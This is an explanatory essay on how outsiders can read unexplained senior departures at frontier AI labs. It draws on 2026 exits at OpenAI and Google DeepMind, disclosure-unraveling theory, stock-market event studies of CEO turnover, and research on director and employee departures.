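# What outsiders can infer from unexplained leadership departures at frontier AI labs

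## Why a missing explanation is hard to interpret

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Senior people leave these companies fairly often, sometimes with a vague public explanation or none. Investors, regulators, staff at other labs and the public mostly cannot watch a lab test its models, and they do not hear what its employees say in meetings. They therefore know much less than insiders do, which economists call information asymmetry. A departure is one of the few internal events that outsiders can see, so they try to infer from it whether the lab still takes safety seriously.

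Joshua Achiam's exit from OpenAI is a typical case. In July 2026 Achiam, the company's chief futurist, announced that he would leave at the end of the month after nearly nine years. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he gave no specific reason. Achiam wrote that he had reflected for a long time and thought he could now pursue the same mission outside a top lab. The article's headline, however, pairs his departure with a deepening rift at OpenAI between commerce and safety, which suggests a cause he had not given.

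That inference may be right. But it answers three separate questions at once, and the evidence for each is different.

### Forced out, over safety, and with what effect

Announcements are a poor guide to whether an executive was forced or pressed to leave, because boards often let people they have pushed out present the exit as a resignation. Outsiders therefore usually depend on leaks. When Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become chairman of the lab and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, people familiar with the matter told Semafor that nobody had forced him out and that he had considered the move for at least a year. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026) relayed their account to Chinese readers. Anonymous sources who know an executive's thinking are likely to pass on the executive's own version. The sources also said that Hassabis had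 already been handing daily control of the Gemini models to his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu. A long handover is more consistent with a voluntary exit than with a sudden dismissal, but it is also consistent with an executive being slowly sidelined.

Knowing whether a leader was forced out does not establish whether safety was the cause. A board can dismiss a leader for weak sales, misconduct, or a lack of candour, which was the reason OpenAI's board gave for removing Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. A voluntary exit does not rule safety out either, because a researcher can resign in protest.

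Most outsiders mainly want to know whether safety conditions are now worse, meaning how well the lab tests, secures and oversees its models and how freely its staff can raise concerns. Knowing that an exit was forced and that safety was the cause does not settle this. A lab may be safer after its board removes a chief executive for ignoring alarming test results, but it would be more dangerous if the chief executive had instead removed the person who kept raising those results. "Left after a disagreement over safety" describes both cases, so outsiders also need to know which side lost the argument. Conditions can also get worse after an exit that had nothing to do with safety, for instance when a head of safety leaves for family reasons and the company does not fill the post.

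The best evidence about safety conditions in Achiam's case predates his resignation by months. He had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, as Platformer revealed in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and Achiam became chief futurist. 吕 dates these changes to February 2026 and adds that Achiam no longer had the power to review products before launch, but cites no source for that claim. OpenAI said the staff were still doing the same kind of work. If Achiam did lose the power to review products, outsiders can infer more about safety at OpenAI from that than from his resignation, and he had been without that power since February, whatever his reasons for leaving in July.

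### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two quantities determine how much an outsider should change their opinion when a departure goes unexplained. The base rate is the share of all abrupt exits that stem from a safety dispute. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely silence is after a safety dispute than after any other kind of exit.

Nobody has a good figure for the base rate, and a reader's impression depends heavily on which list of names they saw. Fortune (2026) listed the year's exits at OpenAI as the leader of the Sora video app, the vice president of OpenAI for Science, the technology chief for business applications, the head of enterprise sales, the chief executive of applications and the head of safety. Only the last of these held a safety post. A passage in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered only the safety and alignment teams, and named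 the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, Achiam, and a former leader of AI safety teams. The first list suggests a company changing its management before it sells shares to the public, while the second suggests an exodus of safety staff. Both lists are accurate, but neither is a representative sample. Even when someone held a safety post, their job title does not show why they left. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, noted that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic, which is consistent both with worry about safety at OpenAI and with a better offer from Anthropic.

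Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 abrupt exits stem from a safety dispute, and that no reason emerges for 70% of those exits and 50% of the others. Then 14 exits over safety disputes and 40 other exits go unexplained, so safety disputes account for 14 of the 54 unexplained exits. A missing explanation, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 (70% divided by 50%), therefore raises the probability of a safety dispute only slightly, from 20% to about 26%.

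We can change one assumption so that the people leaving can speak freely and most of those who leave over safety say so. Silence then follows only 30% of safety disputes, against 60% of other exits, where people often see nothing worth explaining. That gives 6 silent safety disputes and 48 other silent exits. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the probability that a silent exit was over safety falls to about 11%.

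| Invented case | Silent safety disputes (of 20) | Other silent exits (of 80) | Chance of a safety dispute, given silence | Chance of a safety dispute, given some explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers under pressure to keep quiet | 14 | 40 | 26% | 13% |
| Leavers free to speak | 6 | 48 | 11% | 30% |

So the same silence is mild evidence for a safety dispute under one set of assumptions and evidence against it under the other. Which set applies depends largely on what the departing person has signed, especially any non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids former employees to criticise the company. An outsider who does not know whether such a contract exists does not know which row of the table applies.

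As the last column of the table shows, if silence makes a safety dispute more likely, then the mere fact that someone gave an explanation, whatever it says, must make one less likely. The weighted average of the two probabilities must equal the 20% that the example began with. Commentators who treat every unexplained exit as ominous and every explained one as a cover story are ignoring the evidence, because they suspect a safety dispute either way.

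A reader's initial estimate that a safety dispute caused the departure matters more than the lack of an explanation, at least when silence is only about 1.4 times as common after safety disputes as after other exits. At that ratio, someone who began at 5% moves to about 7%, and someone who began at 50% moves to about 58%. Silence would have to be four times as common after safety disputes to move someone from 20% to 50%.

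Companies and departing executives commonly agree on the wording together, often in one settlement. When they do, the second party's silence adds almost no evidence to the first's. If the two decided independently, both silences would count, and two likelihood ratios of 1.4 would multiply to nearly 2, raising the probability from 20% to about 33%.

### The argument that silence means the worst

Economic theory offers a much harsher reading of a missing explanation. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published it in 1981, and economists now call it disclosure unraveling. George Akerlof had earlier shown how a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* recounts, the 1981 papers showed, surprisingly, that this problem need not arise if the law is strong enough to keep sellers from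 lying and truthful statements cost nothing to make. Under those conditions, sellers of good products will reveal what they know, and sellers of bad ones cannot truthfully copy them.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the steps of the argument for firms in general, and they also apply to departures. In an invented example, many labs have each just lost a leader, and the true reasons for the exits are scored from 0 (alarming) to 100 (harmless), with the scores spread evenly. If no lab explains anything, outsiders can only assume the average, 50. Every lab above 50 then looks worse than it should, so it explains itself. The labs still silent now lie between 0 and 50, so outsiders assume 25. Labs between 25 and 50 then do better by explaining, and the assumed score for the rest falls to 12.5. This continues until only the lab with the worst reason has nothing to gain from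 explaining.

In a world like that, investors would rightly take silence to mean the worst possible news. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* describes this as the standard result and cites Stephen Ross's 1979 argument that mandatory disclosure rules are in that case neither necessary nor desirable, because firms will volunteer what they know.

But unraveling requires several conditions that departures from AI labs meet poorly. One is that disclosure must be credible. A lab can publish a safety test, but it is hard to see what it could publish to prove that someone left to spend time with their children. If a lab with a harmless reason cannot prove it, outsiders cannot distinguish its statement from a false one by a lab with an alarming reason, and unraveling does not begin.

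Full unraveling also requires that disclosure does the lab no harm. Suppose the legal risk and bad feeling from explaining an exit are equivalent to losing 30 points. Unraveling then stops at a score of 60. A lab at 55 would end up with 25 if it explained and 30 if it kept quiet, so it keeps quiet, as does every lab below it. Silence still implies worse news than average, but more than half of all exits now go unexplained, including many that are fairly harmless.

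Audiences have to be sceptical enough to think less of labs that stay silent, which people in laboratory experiments often fail to do. They also have to agree on what good news would be. The CLS Blue Sky Blog presents uncertainty about the audience's preferences as a reason for firms to stay silent, and AI labs have unusually divided audiences. If a lab dismissed a leader for holding up releases, some investors would be relieved and safety researchers would be alarmed. The reactions might be reversed if the leader had been rushing releases. A lab that doesn't know whose reaction will matter most therefore has a reason not to explain the departure.

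The remaining condition is that outsiders know there is something to disclose. The best-known reply challenges this condition. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Dye's answer was that investors cannot be sure the manager has any such information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell that manager from one who is withholding bad news.

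The scores show how much difference this makes. Let p be the share of labs that have a reason they could show to outsiders, and let x be the score outsiders assign to a silent lab, written as a fraction of 100. The silent group contains the labs with nothing to show, a share of 1 − p with an average score of ½, and the labs hiding a score below x, a share of px with an average of x/2. Outsiders who judge correctly will therefore settle where

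x = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px].

If half of labs have something to show (p = 0.5), x is about 0.41, so outsiders should rate a silent lab at 41, not far below the overall average of 50. If nine labs in ten have something to show, the rating drops to 24. It reaches zero only if every lab has something to show and outsiders know it. A harsh reading of silence is therefore justified only when outsiders are nearly certain that the lab is holding something back. That near-certainty is often reasonable for a dismissal, because someone had grounds for the decision, but much less so for a resignation. Achiam said that no particular event led to his resignation, and if that is true, OpenAI had nothing to publish.

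### Innocent causes of silence

Even when a lab has a clear reason for a departure, it may withhold it on grounds unrelated to safety. Illness, family trouble and personal complaints are private, and a company that published them would wrong the person and invite a lawsuit. A company that accuses a former executive of something it cannot prove may also have to pay damages for defamation. This risk grows with the seriousness of the accusation, so a company may explain a trivial disagreement but stay silent about a serious one. Settlement terms often limit both sides to an agreed sentence or two. Where litigation is pending or likely, lawyers tell everyone to say nothing, because any statement can later be used as evidence. Sometimes the company simply lets the departing person write the announcement as a courtesy, and people writing their own farewells prefer to thank their colleagues rather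 than explain why they left.

None of these causes excludes a safety dispute, since an executive who loses a fight over safety may also sign a settlement and threaten to sue. But these causes make silence common after exits of every kind, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, where silence carries no information. An outsider learns nothing from silence at a lab whose lawyers allow no comment on any departure, but silence deserves more attention at a lab that normally explains why its leaders leave.

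## How stock markets react when a chief executive leaves without a clear reason

Disclosure unraveling is a prediction about how investors should read silence, and share prices show how they actually read it, at least when the chief executive of a listed company leaves. *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019) opens with two cases. The clothing company Phillips-Van Heusen announced a change of chief executive in February 2006 without giving a reason, and its shares fell 2% that day and kept falling for several more days. Symantec, which made security software, announced in July 2012 that it had fired its chief executive, and its shares rose 13.5%. These cases are consistent with investors disliking silence and welcoming frankness, but two cases are too few to establish that, and larger studies have produced conflicting results on whether vagueness hurts or helps a company's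 share price.

### How researchers isolate the reaction

To separate the effect of an announcement from everything else that moves a share price, economists use a method called an event study. They take about a year of daily prices from before the announcement and estimate how the company's shares normally move when the whole market moves. That gives an expected return for each later day, and whatever is left over is the abnormal return:

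abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b are the estimates from the earlier year. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, the shares should rise 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%. If they fall 3% instead, the abnormal return is −4.5%. Researchers add up each company's abnormal returns for the days around the announcement, then average the totals across many companies so that unrelated news mostly cancels out.

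The measured reaction depends on how many days around the announcement a study includes. Three days may be too few to capture leaks beforehand or delayed reactions afterwards, while three weeks include more unrelated news. Prices also respond only to surprises, so if investors already expected a chief executive to go, the announcement may barely move the shares, however important the departure is.

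### Falls after unexplained dismissals

The main evidence that vagueness is costly comes from *CEO Turnovers* (2021). The paper examined 735 changes of chief executive between 2003 and 2012 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms. It judged 187 of them forced, based on press coverage. Company statements or articles citing a reliable source gave a reason in 115 of these cases: poor performance in 60, business misconduct in 24, internal conflict in 14, and early retirement or ethical misconduct in 17. In the other 72, the board said only that the chief executive had resigned, had left by mutual agreement or wanted to pursue other interests.

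The researchers had usable share prices for 181 of the forced exits. Average abnormal returns were as follows.

| Reason for the forced exit | Cases | Three days around the announcement | Five days around the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 70 | −0.7% | −3.2% |
| Any clear reason | 111 | +1.4% | +1.5% |
| Of these, performance | 57 | +2.2% | +2.7% |
| Of these, misconduct, conflict or other | 54 | +0.4% | +0.4% |

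Over five days, shares in companies that gave no clear reason for their chief executive's departure did 4.7 percentage points worse than shares in companies that gave one. The gap was still 4.2 points after adjusting for the company's size and past share performance, the chief executive's age and tenure, and a few other differences.

The three-day result is much weaker, since a fall of 0.7% among 70 companies could easily be chance. Because the same companies appear in both columns, about 2.5 of the 3.2 points must have come on the two outer days, two days before the announcement and two days after it. That is odd if investors were reacting to the wording. A fall two days afterwards might be a delayed reaction or a response to reporters' follow-up stories. A fall two days before cannot be a reaction to wording nobody had seen yet, and more likely reflects a leak or the bad news that got the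 chief executive fired. The averages do not show how the fall was split between those two days.

The bottom half of the table also suggests that whether investors reward openness depends on the reason disclosed. They reacted well when they learned that the board had removed someone for poor results, but the shares hardly moved when the reason was misconduct or conflict. A dismissal over safety would probably belong in that last row, so the study gives little reason to expect that disclosing it would raise a lab's share price, though disclosure might still prevent a fall.

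Some researchers think that silence lowers the share price by making investors less certain about the company. *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility* (Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg, 2003) offers some support. In a sample of 872 changes of chief executive between 1979 and 1995, share prices became more volatile afterwards, and more so when the exit was forced. But a board has an easy reason to give after profits collapse, while a board that gives no reason may be hiding something that would have lowered the share price anyway. We therefore cannot tell how much of a fall in price after an unexplained exit is due to the silence and how much to any bad news the board concealed.

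These averages are also of little use for judging any single company. The published statistics imply that reactions to unexplained dismissals had a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points. If reactions followed a bell curve, about 63% of unexplained dismissals led to an abnormal fall in the share price, compared with about 44% of explained ones.

The counts of reasons give a rough substitute for the missing base rate. A dispute over safety would mostly count as internal conflict, a category that also covered differences over strategy. Such conflicts made up 14 of the 187 forced exits, or 7%. If every unexplained exit was also a hidden conflict, the share would be 46%. The true figure for ordinary companies lies between the two, but AI labs may well differ because their staff argue about safety a great deal.

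### Smaller falls when a dismissal looks voluntary

*Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* (John, Liu and colleagues, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that companies can protect their share price by presenting a dismissal as a voluntary exit. The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019). It covers 750 changes of chief executive at S&P 1500 companies between 2004 and 2014, 125 of which the researchers classed as forced. They measured returns over three weeks, starting the week before the announcement, because news might have leaked early and trading stayed unusually heavy into the week after.

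They also counted the stock analysts who published forecasts for each company, as a measure of how much outsiders knew about it. For forced exits, the average abnormal return was −4.1% at companies with ten or fewer analysts and +0.6% at companies with more than ten, though the second figure could be chance. Voluntary exits had little effect in either group. The researchers suggest that investors in a little-followed company learn from the dismissal that its chief executive was worse than they had thought, while investors in a well-followed company already knew and are glad to see a replacement.

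If that is right, companies that few analysts follow have the most to gain from disguising dismissals, and they seem to have done so more often. By the researchers' count, companies followed by ten or fewer analysts presented 45 of 76 forced exits as voluntary, compared with 5 of 14 at companies followed by more than twenty. At the little-followed companies, returns were 6.5 percentage points higher after a disguised dismissal than after an open one, with a wide margin of error of about 1.4 to 11.6 points. At better-followed companies, the difference was 3.7 points and could be due to chance.

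Disguising a dismissal seems to have reduced the losses at little-followed companies without turning them into gains. If the researchers' statistical adjustments made little difference, an average of −4.1% and a gap of 6.5 points imply that these companies' stocks lost about 8% after open dismissals and about 1.5% after disguised ones. The benefit was slightly smaller, and less certain statistically, when the company released no other news at the same time. The researchers suggest that investors looked at the departure more closely when no other news distracted them.

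The version that John and colleagues revised in February 2024 nearly doubles the sample, to 1,419 announcements. Its abstract again reports that companies disguise dismissals when outsiders know little about the company, and that this softens the market's reaction. The abstract doesn't give the size of the benefit, so the 6.5 points remain an estimate from 76 exits in the smaller sample. It also describes the reaction to forced exits as generally negative, whereas the 2019 draft concluded that investors in well-followed companies react positively.

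### Why the two results disagree

The results conflict partly because the two teams compared vague announcements with different kinds of departure. In *CEO Turnovers*, about half of the explained dismissals were for poor performance, and investors welcomed those dismissals. In the 2019 draft, the comparison group was exits that the press reported as firings or linked to policy differences, pressure from stakeholders or unethical behaviour. The researchers note that a company cannot disguise a departure that followed illegal or unethical conduct, so known scandals all fall in this openly forced group. Some of the 6.5 points must therefore come from the scandals themselves.

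That explanation is incomplete, because in *CEO Turnovers* even departures over misconduct or conflict led to better returns than departures with no stated reason. The length of the window over which returns are measured may explain this, since a scandal often becomes public before the chief executive leaves. If the share price collapsed on a Monday and the chief executive resigned the following Monday, a three-week window would include the collapse but a five-day window would miss it. Misconduct would then seem to do much less damage in the study with the shorter window.

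The two studies could also classify the same announcement in opposite ways. Suppose a company says that its 54-year-old chief executive is resigning after a disappointing year. *CEO Turnovers* counted even a hint about performance as a clear reason. The 2019 draft's rules could make the exit a disguised dismissal, because the company called it a resignation. If investors reacted well, their reaction would count as evidence for openness in the first study and for disguise in the second.

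The bigger problem with the 2019 draft is that nobody observed the disguise directly. The draft classed the exit of a chief executive under 60 as forced unless the press reported death, poor health or another job as the reason, or a retirement announced at least six months ahead. It counted such an exit as a disguised dismissal if the company had presented it as voluntary. It moved some exits back to the voluntary group, for instance when the person soon found a comparable job elsewhere. But a wealthy 55-year-old who had tired of the work would still count as a disguised dismissal. Real voluntary exits barely moved share prices, so such mistakes pull the average reaction to "disguised" dismissals towards zero and make disguise look more effective than it is.

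A rough estimate of how much misclassification matters assumes that disguise has no effect, so shares fall 8% after disguised and open dismissals alike. It also assumes that shares rise 0.8% after voluntary exits misclassified as disguised dismissals, the average for voluntary exits at little-followed companies. Misclassification alone would then explain the whole 6.5-point gap only if it affected about three-quarters of the 45 cases, which seems too many. If it affected a third, it would explain about 2.9 points, a little under half of the gap. Misclassification and scandals together could plausibly account for most of it.

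*CEO Turnovers* used a similar age rule, so its unexplained dismissals probably include some voluntary exits too. In this case, the errors would make the average fall look smaller than it really was. A graded measure of pressure, such as the Push-out Score, would avoid forcing doubtful cases into one category or the other.

The studies also treated temporary successors differently. The 2019 draft leaves out 110 changes in which an interim chief executive took over. *CEO Turnovers* kept such cases, and about half of its forced exits had no permanent successor in place. Investors seem to worry when there isn't one. *Share Price Reactions to CEO Departure Announcements Event Study*, which also looked at American companies, found an average abnormal return of −3.6% when the board made only a temporary arrangement. *CEO Turnovers* adjusts for whether the successor came from outside the company,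 but not for whether there was a permanent successor. Boards that fire someone in a hurry may be less likely to explain it and less likely to have a replacement ready, so the lack of a successor may account for part of the fall in share price that appears to come from the board's silence.

These differences make the two findings easier to reconcile. Investors have more reason to worry when they can see that the board fired a chief executive, but not why, than when they believe the executive retired. That would explain why disguising a firing as a retirement had a clear benefit only at companies that few analysts followed. It also suggests that a prominent AI lab would gain little from a vague announcement, since reporters usually find out within days whether the exit was forced. The evidence that withholding the reason for a known firing lowers the share price is moderate at best, given how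 little the shares moved over three days.

### Companies that announced nothing

Event studies need an announcement, so they miss companies that let a chief executive go without telling the market. Dedman and Lin (2002), in *Shareholder wealth effects of CEO departures*, found that many firms on the UK's All Share Index did this between 1990 and 1995. These firms had worse records than those that made an official announcement, and were more likely to fail later.

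This is more direct evidence than a share price because it shows what happened to the silent companies rather than what investors guessed about them. It fits a partial version of unraveling, in which firms with bad news are more likely to keep quiet. It does not show that silence revealed anything new, since a firm's poor record could already have led people to expect trouble. These companies were also silent about the departure itself, unlike a lab that announces an exit but withholds the reason. A lab's commercial failure would also be a separate matter from its safety.

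### Chief executives who died in office

When a chief executive is dismissed, investors react both to the loss of the person and to what the decision implies about the company. Deaths help separate these effects because they involve no decision by the board, and so no reason for it to hide. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised May 2026) covers 449 deaths of serving chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. It focuses on the 152 sudden deaths, such as accidents or heart attacks with no earlier sign of illness.

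The average abnormal return after a sudden death was −1.7% on the day of the announcement and −1.0% over four days, though the four-day figure could be due to chance. But in a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Investors evidently thought some companies would be better off under a different leader.

After a sudden death, shares fell by an average of 6.7% among the smallest third of companies but rose by 1.6% among the largest third. The median company in that sample had assets of only $92 million, and the S&P 1500 companies in the studies of dismissals were mostly much bigger. For a company of that size, losing its leader overnight cost shareholders little or nothing on average. The falls of 3% to 4% after some forced exits are therefore hard to explain by the loss of the person alone. They more likely reflect what investors thought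 the dismissal revealed, or the disorder around it.

Some chief executives are also harder to replace than others. Shares in companies that had gone public within the past six years fell by 4.0% on average after a chief executive died suddenly. The average fall was 5.9% when a founder under 59 died, but shares rose by 7.0% on average when a founder over 65 died. Jenter and colleagues suggest that older founders are often entrenched, so the board cannot easily remove them even when shareholders want it to.

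### What a share price leaves out

Investors seem to know something about how losing a leader will affect a business. Companies whose shares fell most after a leader's sudden death were 8.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to fail over the next three years. But a share price is an estimate of future profit, so it reflects safety only where safety affects profit.

A lab's share price and its safety can easily move in opposite directions. For example, shares could rise after a lab dismisses a leader for holding up releases. A fall in the share price would not prove that safety had got worse, since investors might fear that researchers would follow their old boss to a competitor. Share prices also don't reflect the full harm of an accident that would bankrupt the company. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so such an accident costs them the same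 whether it harms a hundred people or a million.

In *The Limitations of Stock Market Efficiency*, Huang, Kang and Gorton (2017) argue, in the context of changes of chief executive, that share prices are more informative when the information has less social value. If the same holds for AI labs, share prices will be least informative about what the public most needs to know.

The share price on the day of the announcement is incomplete even as a forecast of profit. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CEO turnover, sequential disclosure, and stock returns*, found that after a forced exit the shares tend to drop sharply when the company next releases important information, and then recover. New chief executives often lower expectations by publishing bad news first and saving good news for later, and investors fail to allow for this. Outsiders should therefore be careful with a successor's gloomy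 statements soon after a dismissal. The statements may describe real problems, but a new leader has a reason to stress problems that can be blamed on a predecessor.

Most AI labs have had no share price of their own, so for them these questions have been hypothetical. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares depend heavily on advertising. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, traders could react only through companies such as Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI but had many other businesses. Private labs are valued when they raise money, but the rounds are usually months apart, which is too long for an event study. The research also covers chief executives, while many of the departures that worry outsiders involve heads of safety or senior researchers, whose exits might not move a share price.

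If a lab listed its shares, outsiders could see daily prices. But it would be a recently listed company, quite possibly run by a founder under 59, and at companies like that the chief executive's sudden death has lowered the share price by 4% to 6% on average. The loss of the founder could therefore be enough to explain a fall of that size after a founder's unexplained exit.

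## Whether the manner of a departure predicts later trouble

Most AI labs have no share price, so outsiders usually need other evidence. Signs in the announcement mainly help them judge whether the leader was forced out. What happened to other companies after similar exits comes closer to showing whether conditions inside the lab were getting worse, although researchers have mostly measured trouble as false financial accounts, lawsuits and poor returns rather than unsafe products.

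### Scoring the announcement

Daniel Schauber, a financial journalist who owns the research firm exechange, devised the Push-out Score to estimate how likely it is that a company forced out its chief executive or finance chief. Analysts check nine things: the form of the announcement, its language, the executive's age, the notice period, the length of tenure, the recent share price, the official reason, the circumstances and the plans for a successor. Each one that looks suspicious adds a point. An openly announced dismissal automatically scores 10.

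Tayan's *Retired or Fired* gives the example of the chief executive of the snack maker Snyder's-Lance, whose exit in April 2017 scored 8. The company announced his departure in the same press release as its quarterly earnings (form) and thanked him briefly, without praise, regret or good wishes (language). He was 57 (age) and had left six days before the announcement (notice). The shares had done poorly (share price), and the company had only an interim replacement (succession). Only his four years in the job did not count against a voluntary exit, so the official reason and the circumstances must each have added a point, presumably because the company also referred to "recent performance challenges".

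These eight points are not independent evidence, because a company with bad results will tend to have a weak share price, difficult circumstances and little to praise, whether or not the board fired anyone. The scoring also depends on judgement. Tayan lists four warning signs for the finance chief of the engineering company Fluor, who announced his retirement in March 2017, but exechange gave that exit a score of only 3.

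Tayan and two colleagues, Ian Gow and David Larcker, looked at the scores of 226 departures between November 2016 and April 2017. Of these, 72 scored 3 or less, 43 scored 8 or more, and the other 111, nearly half, fell in the ambiguous middle. That helps explain why earlier researchers, who had to classify every exit as forced or voluntary, put the share of forced exits anywhere from 3% to 40%.

The latest figures come from exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), which covers 2,705 chief executives who left large American companies between 2017 and 2025. About 33% of the departures scored 8 or more, which exechange counts as forced. That share was lowest in 2017, at 18.7%, and highest in 2024, at 41.6%. In 2025 it was 39.8%. Companies commonly leave exits unexplained, giving no reason in 30.8% of announcements.

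Some stock phrases go with higher scores than others. Chief executives who left "to pursue other opportunities" averaged 7.6, and those who left for "personal reasons" averaged 7.2. Those who left to spend time with their family averaged 5.7, the same as departing chief executives in general, although cynics mock that explanation most. In an earlier Stanford analysis of 1,399 exits, which Board Agenda reported in 2022, about 10% of chief executives who "retired" had scores of 8 or more, compared with 41% of those who "stepped down" and 56% of those who "resigned". These patterns are partly circular, because the language and the official reason are two of the nine signs used to calculate the score.

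The larger weakness is that the score has not been checked against cases where the truth is known. Tayan leaves open whether the system is accurate. He and his colleagues did find that share prices moved more, in both directions, after high-scoring exits, but that shows only that investors thought those exits mattered.

Individual scores can occasionally be checked. Starbucks announced in August 2024 that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down", and exechange scored the exit at 9. The next day Starbucks stated in a regulatory filing that it had terminated him without cause and that his departure was not related to any disagreement. The score was right about that exit, but a real test would need many such cases, scored by people who did not know the outcome. It would also have to include exits with low scores, to find out how many forced exits the system misses.

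Until someone does this, a score of 8 should not be read as an 80% probability that the company pushed the executive out. Suppose a 50-year-old chief executive in her second year becomes seriously ill, keeps the diagnosis private and leaves the next day with no successor ready. She would score on age, tenure, notice, official reason and succession. If the share price had also been falling, her score would be 6, and exechange treats a score above 5 as strong reason to suspect a push.

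### Directors who leave when nobody expected it

The best evidence on what follows a departure concerns independent directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for it. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examines whether trouble followed within a year of their exits. A version dated December 2015 covers 7,154 departures from 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010.

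Most directors leave because they are old, so the researchers first had to find the departures that age and other ordinary causes did not explain. They estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, other jobs, meeting attendance and the company's recent performance. They called a departure a surprise if the director had left despite an estimated chance of staying above 75%, and about 30% of departures met that test.

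Departures taken as a whole did not predict bad events. Surprise departures did, by the following amounts.

| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise exit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of accounts involving irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| A month with an extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
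| Any of these, or a takeover that investors received badly | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

In the first row, the risk of irregular accounts rises by 25%, but only from about 1.6% to 2%. For all bad events together, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1.2. Out of 100 companies that unexpectedly lost a director, about 78 had none of these events in the following year, and about 19 of the other 22 would have had at least one anyway.

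The researchers also tested whether losing a director causes trouble or whether directors leave because they see trouble coming. A director's death is not a response to expected trouble, so if the loss itself caused trouble, bad events should become more common after deaths too. The researchers found no statistically reliable increase in bad events overall after the 124 deaths in the sample. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they anticipate trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work.

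That conclusion is plausible, but the test was too imprecise to establish it. Using only sudden deaths, the researchers estimated a causal effect of 3.6 percentage points, which is as large as the increase they were trying to explain but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The data are therefore consistent with the loss of a director causing all of the increase or none of it.

If a safety lead left an AI lab because of problems they had already seen, a capable replacement does not remove those problems. A capable replacement would remove most of the concern if the lab is less safe because it lost that person. This second explanation is more likely for a safety lead than for a director, because a safety lead runs the work every day while a director attends a few meetings a year.

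### Whether directors give their real reasons

Directors almost never say that they left over a disagreement. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) examined 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024, and found that companies disclosed a disagreement in four of them. The sample includes only companies still in the index at the time of the study, so it leaves out those that collapsed, where open quarrels may have been more common.

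Some of the other exits did involve disagreements. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company's filing mentioned no dispute, but later reports said that he had been frustrated with its metaverse policy, among other disputes, and had raised his concerns at a board meeting before he left. Eckstein and Granov point out that directors who protest can find it hard to get other board seats and may fear being sued, while their companies fear lawsuits and a fall in the share price.

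The absence of a stated disagreement therefore provides almost no reassurance. Suppose that 5% of the resignations, about 190, were over disagreements. Then at least 186 of those 190 filings, or 98%, contained no stated disagreement, compared with 100% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so a filing without a stated disagreement should hardly change an outsider's estimate of whether there was one.

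It is less clear whether a vague reason is a worse sign than a specific one. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found that directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to do badly, and that they tended to hide this behind harmless reasons nobody could check. A working paper by the same researchers, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, reported that companies did worse afterwards when the director gave an ambiguous reason, an uncheckable one or none. But another version of the paper found no relation between the kind of reason and the company's later performance, and more lawsuits after resignations of every kind. Because the results differ between versions, outsiders should not put much weight on the wording of the stated reason.

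A director's actions before resigning may be more useful. *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* (Yang) studies a Chinese law that sharply raised the penalties for directors who failed to catch false accounts. More directors resigned after the law, especially from companies already more likely to misreport, and many had earlier voted against proposals about financial reporting. It is harder to explain away an objection recorded before a director leaves than a farewell message written afterwards.

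### When ordinary employees leave

Ordinary employees also know things that investors do not, and far more of them leave. *Information dispersion across employees and stock returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2021) tests whether their movements predict a company's stock returns. For a January 2020 version, the researchers collected the LinkedIn profiles of about a million people who had worked at the largest listed American companies. For each month, they subtracted the number of people who joined each company from the number who left, then compared the quarter of companies with the most net departures to the quarter with the fewest.

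Shares of the companies that lost the most staff later did worse, by about 0.3 percentage points a month before adjusting for risk and 0.42 after. The gap was about 1.1 points a month in the three years after a company went public. Departures of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns well, while departures of other staff were less predictive. This is encouraging for anyone watching AI labs, where many of the staff are engineers and scientists.

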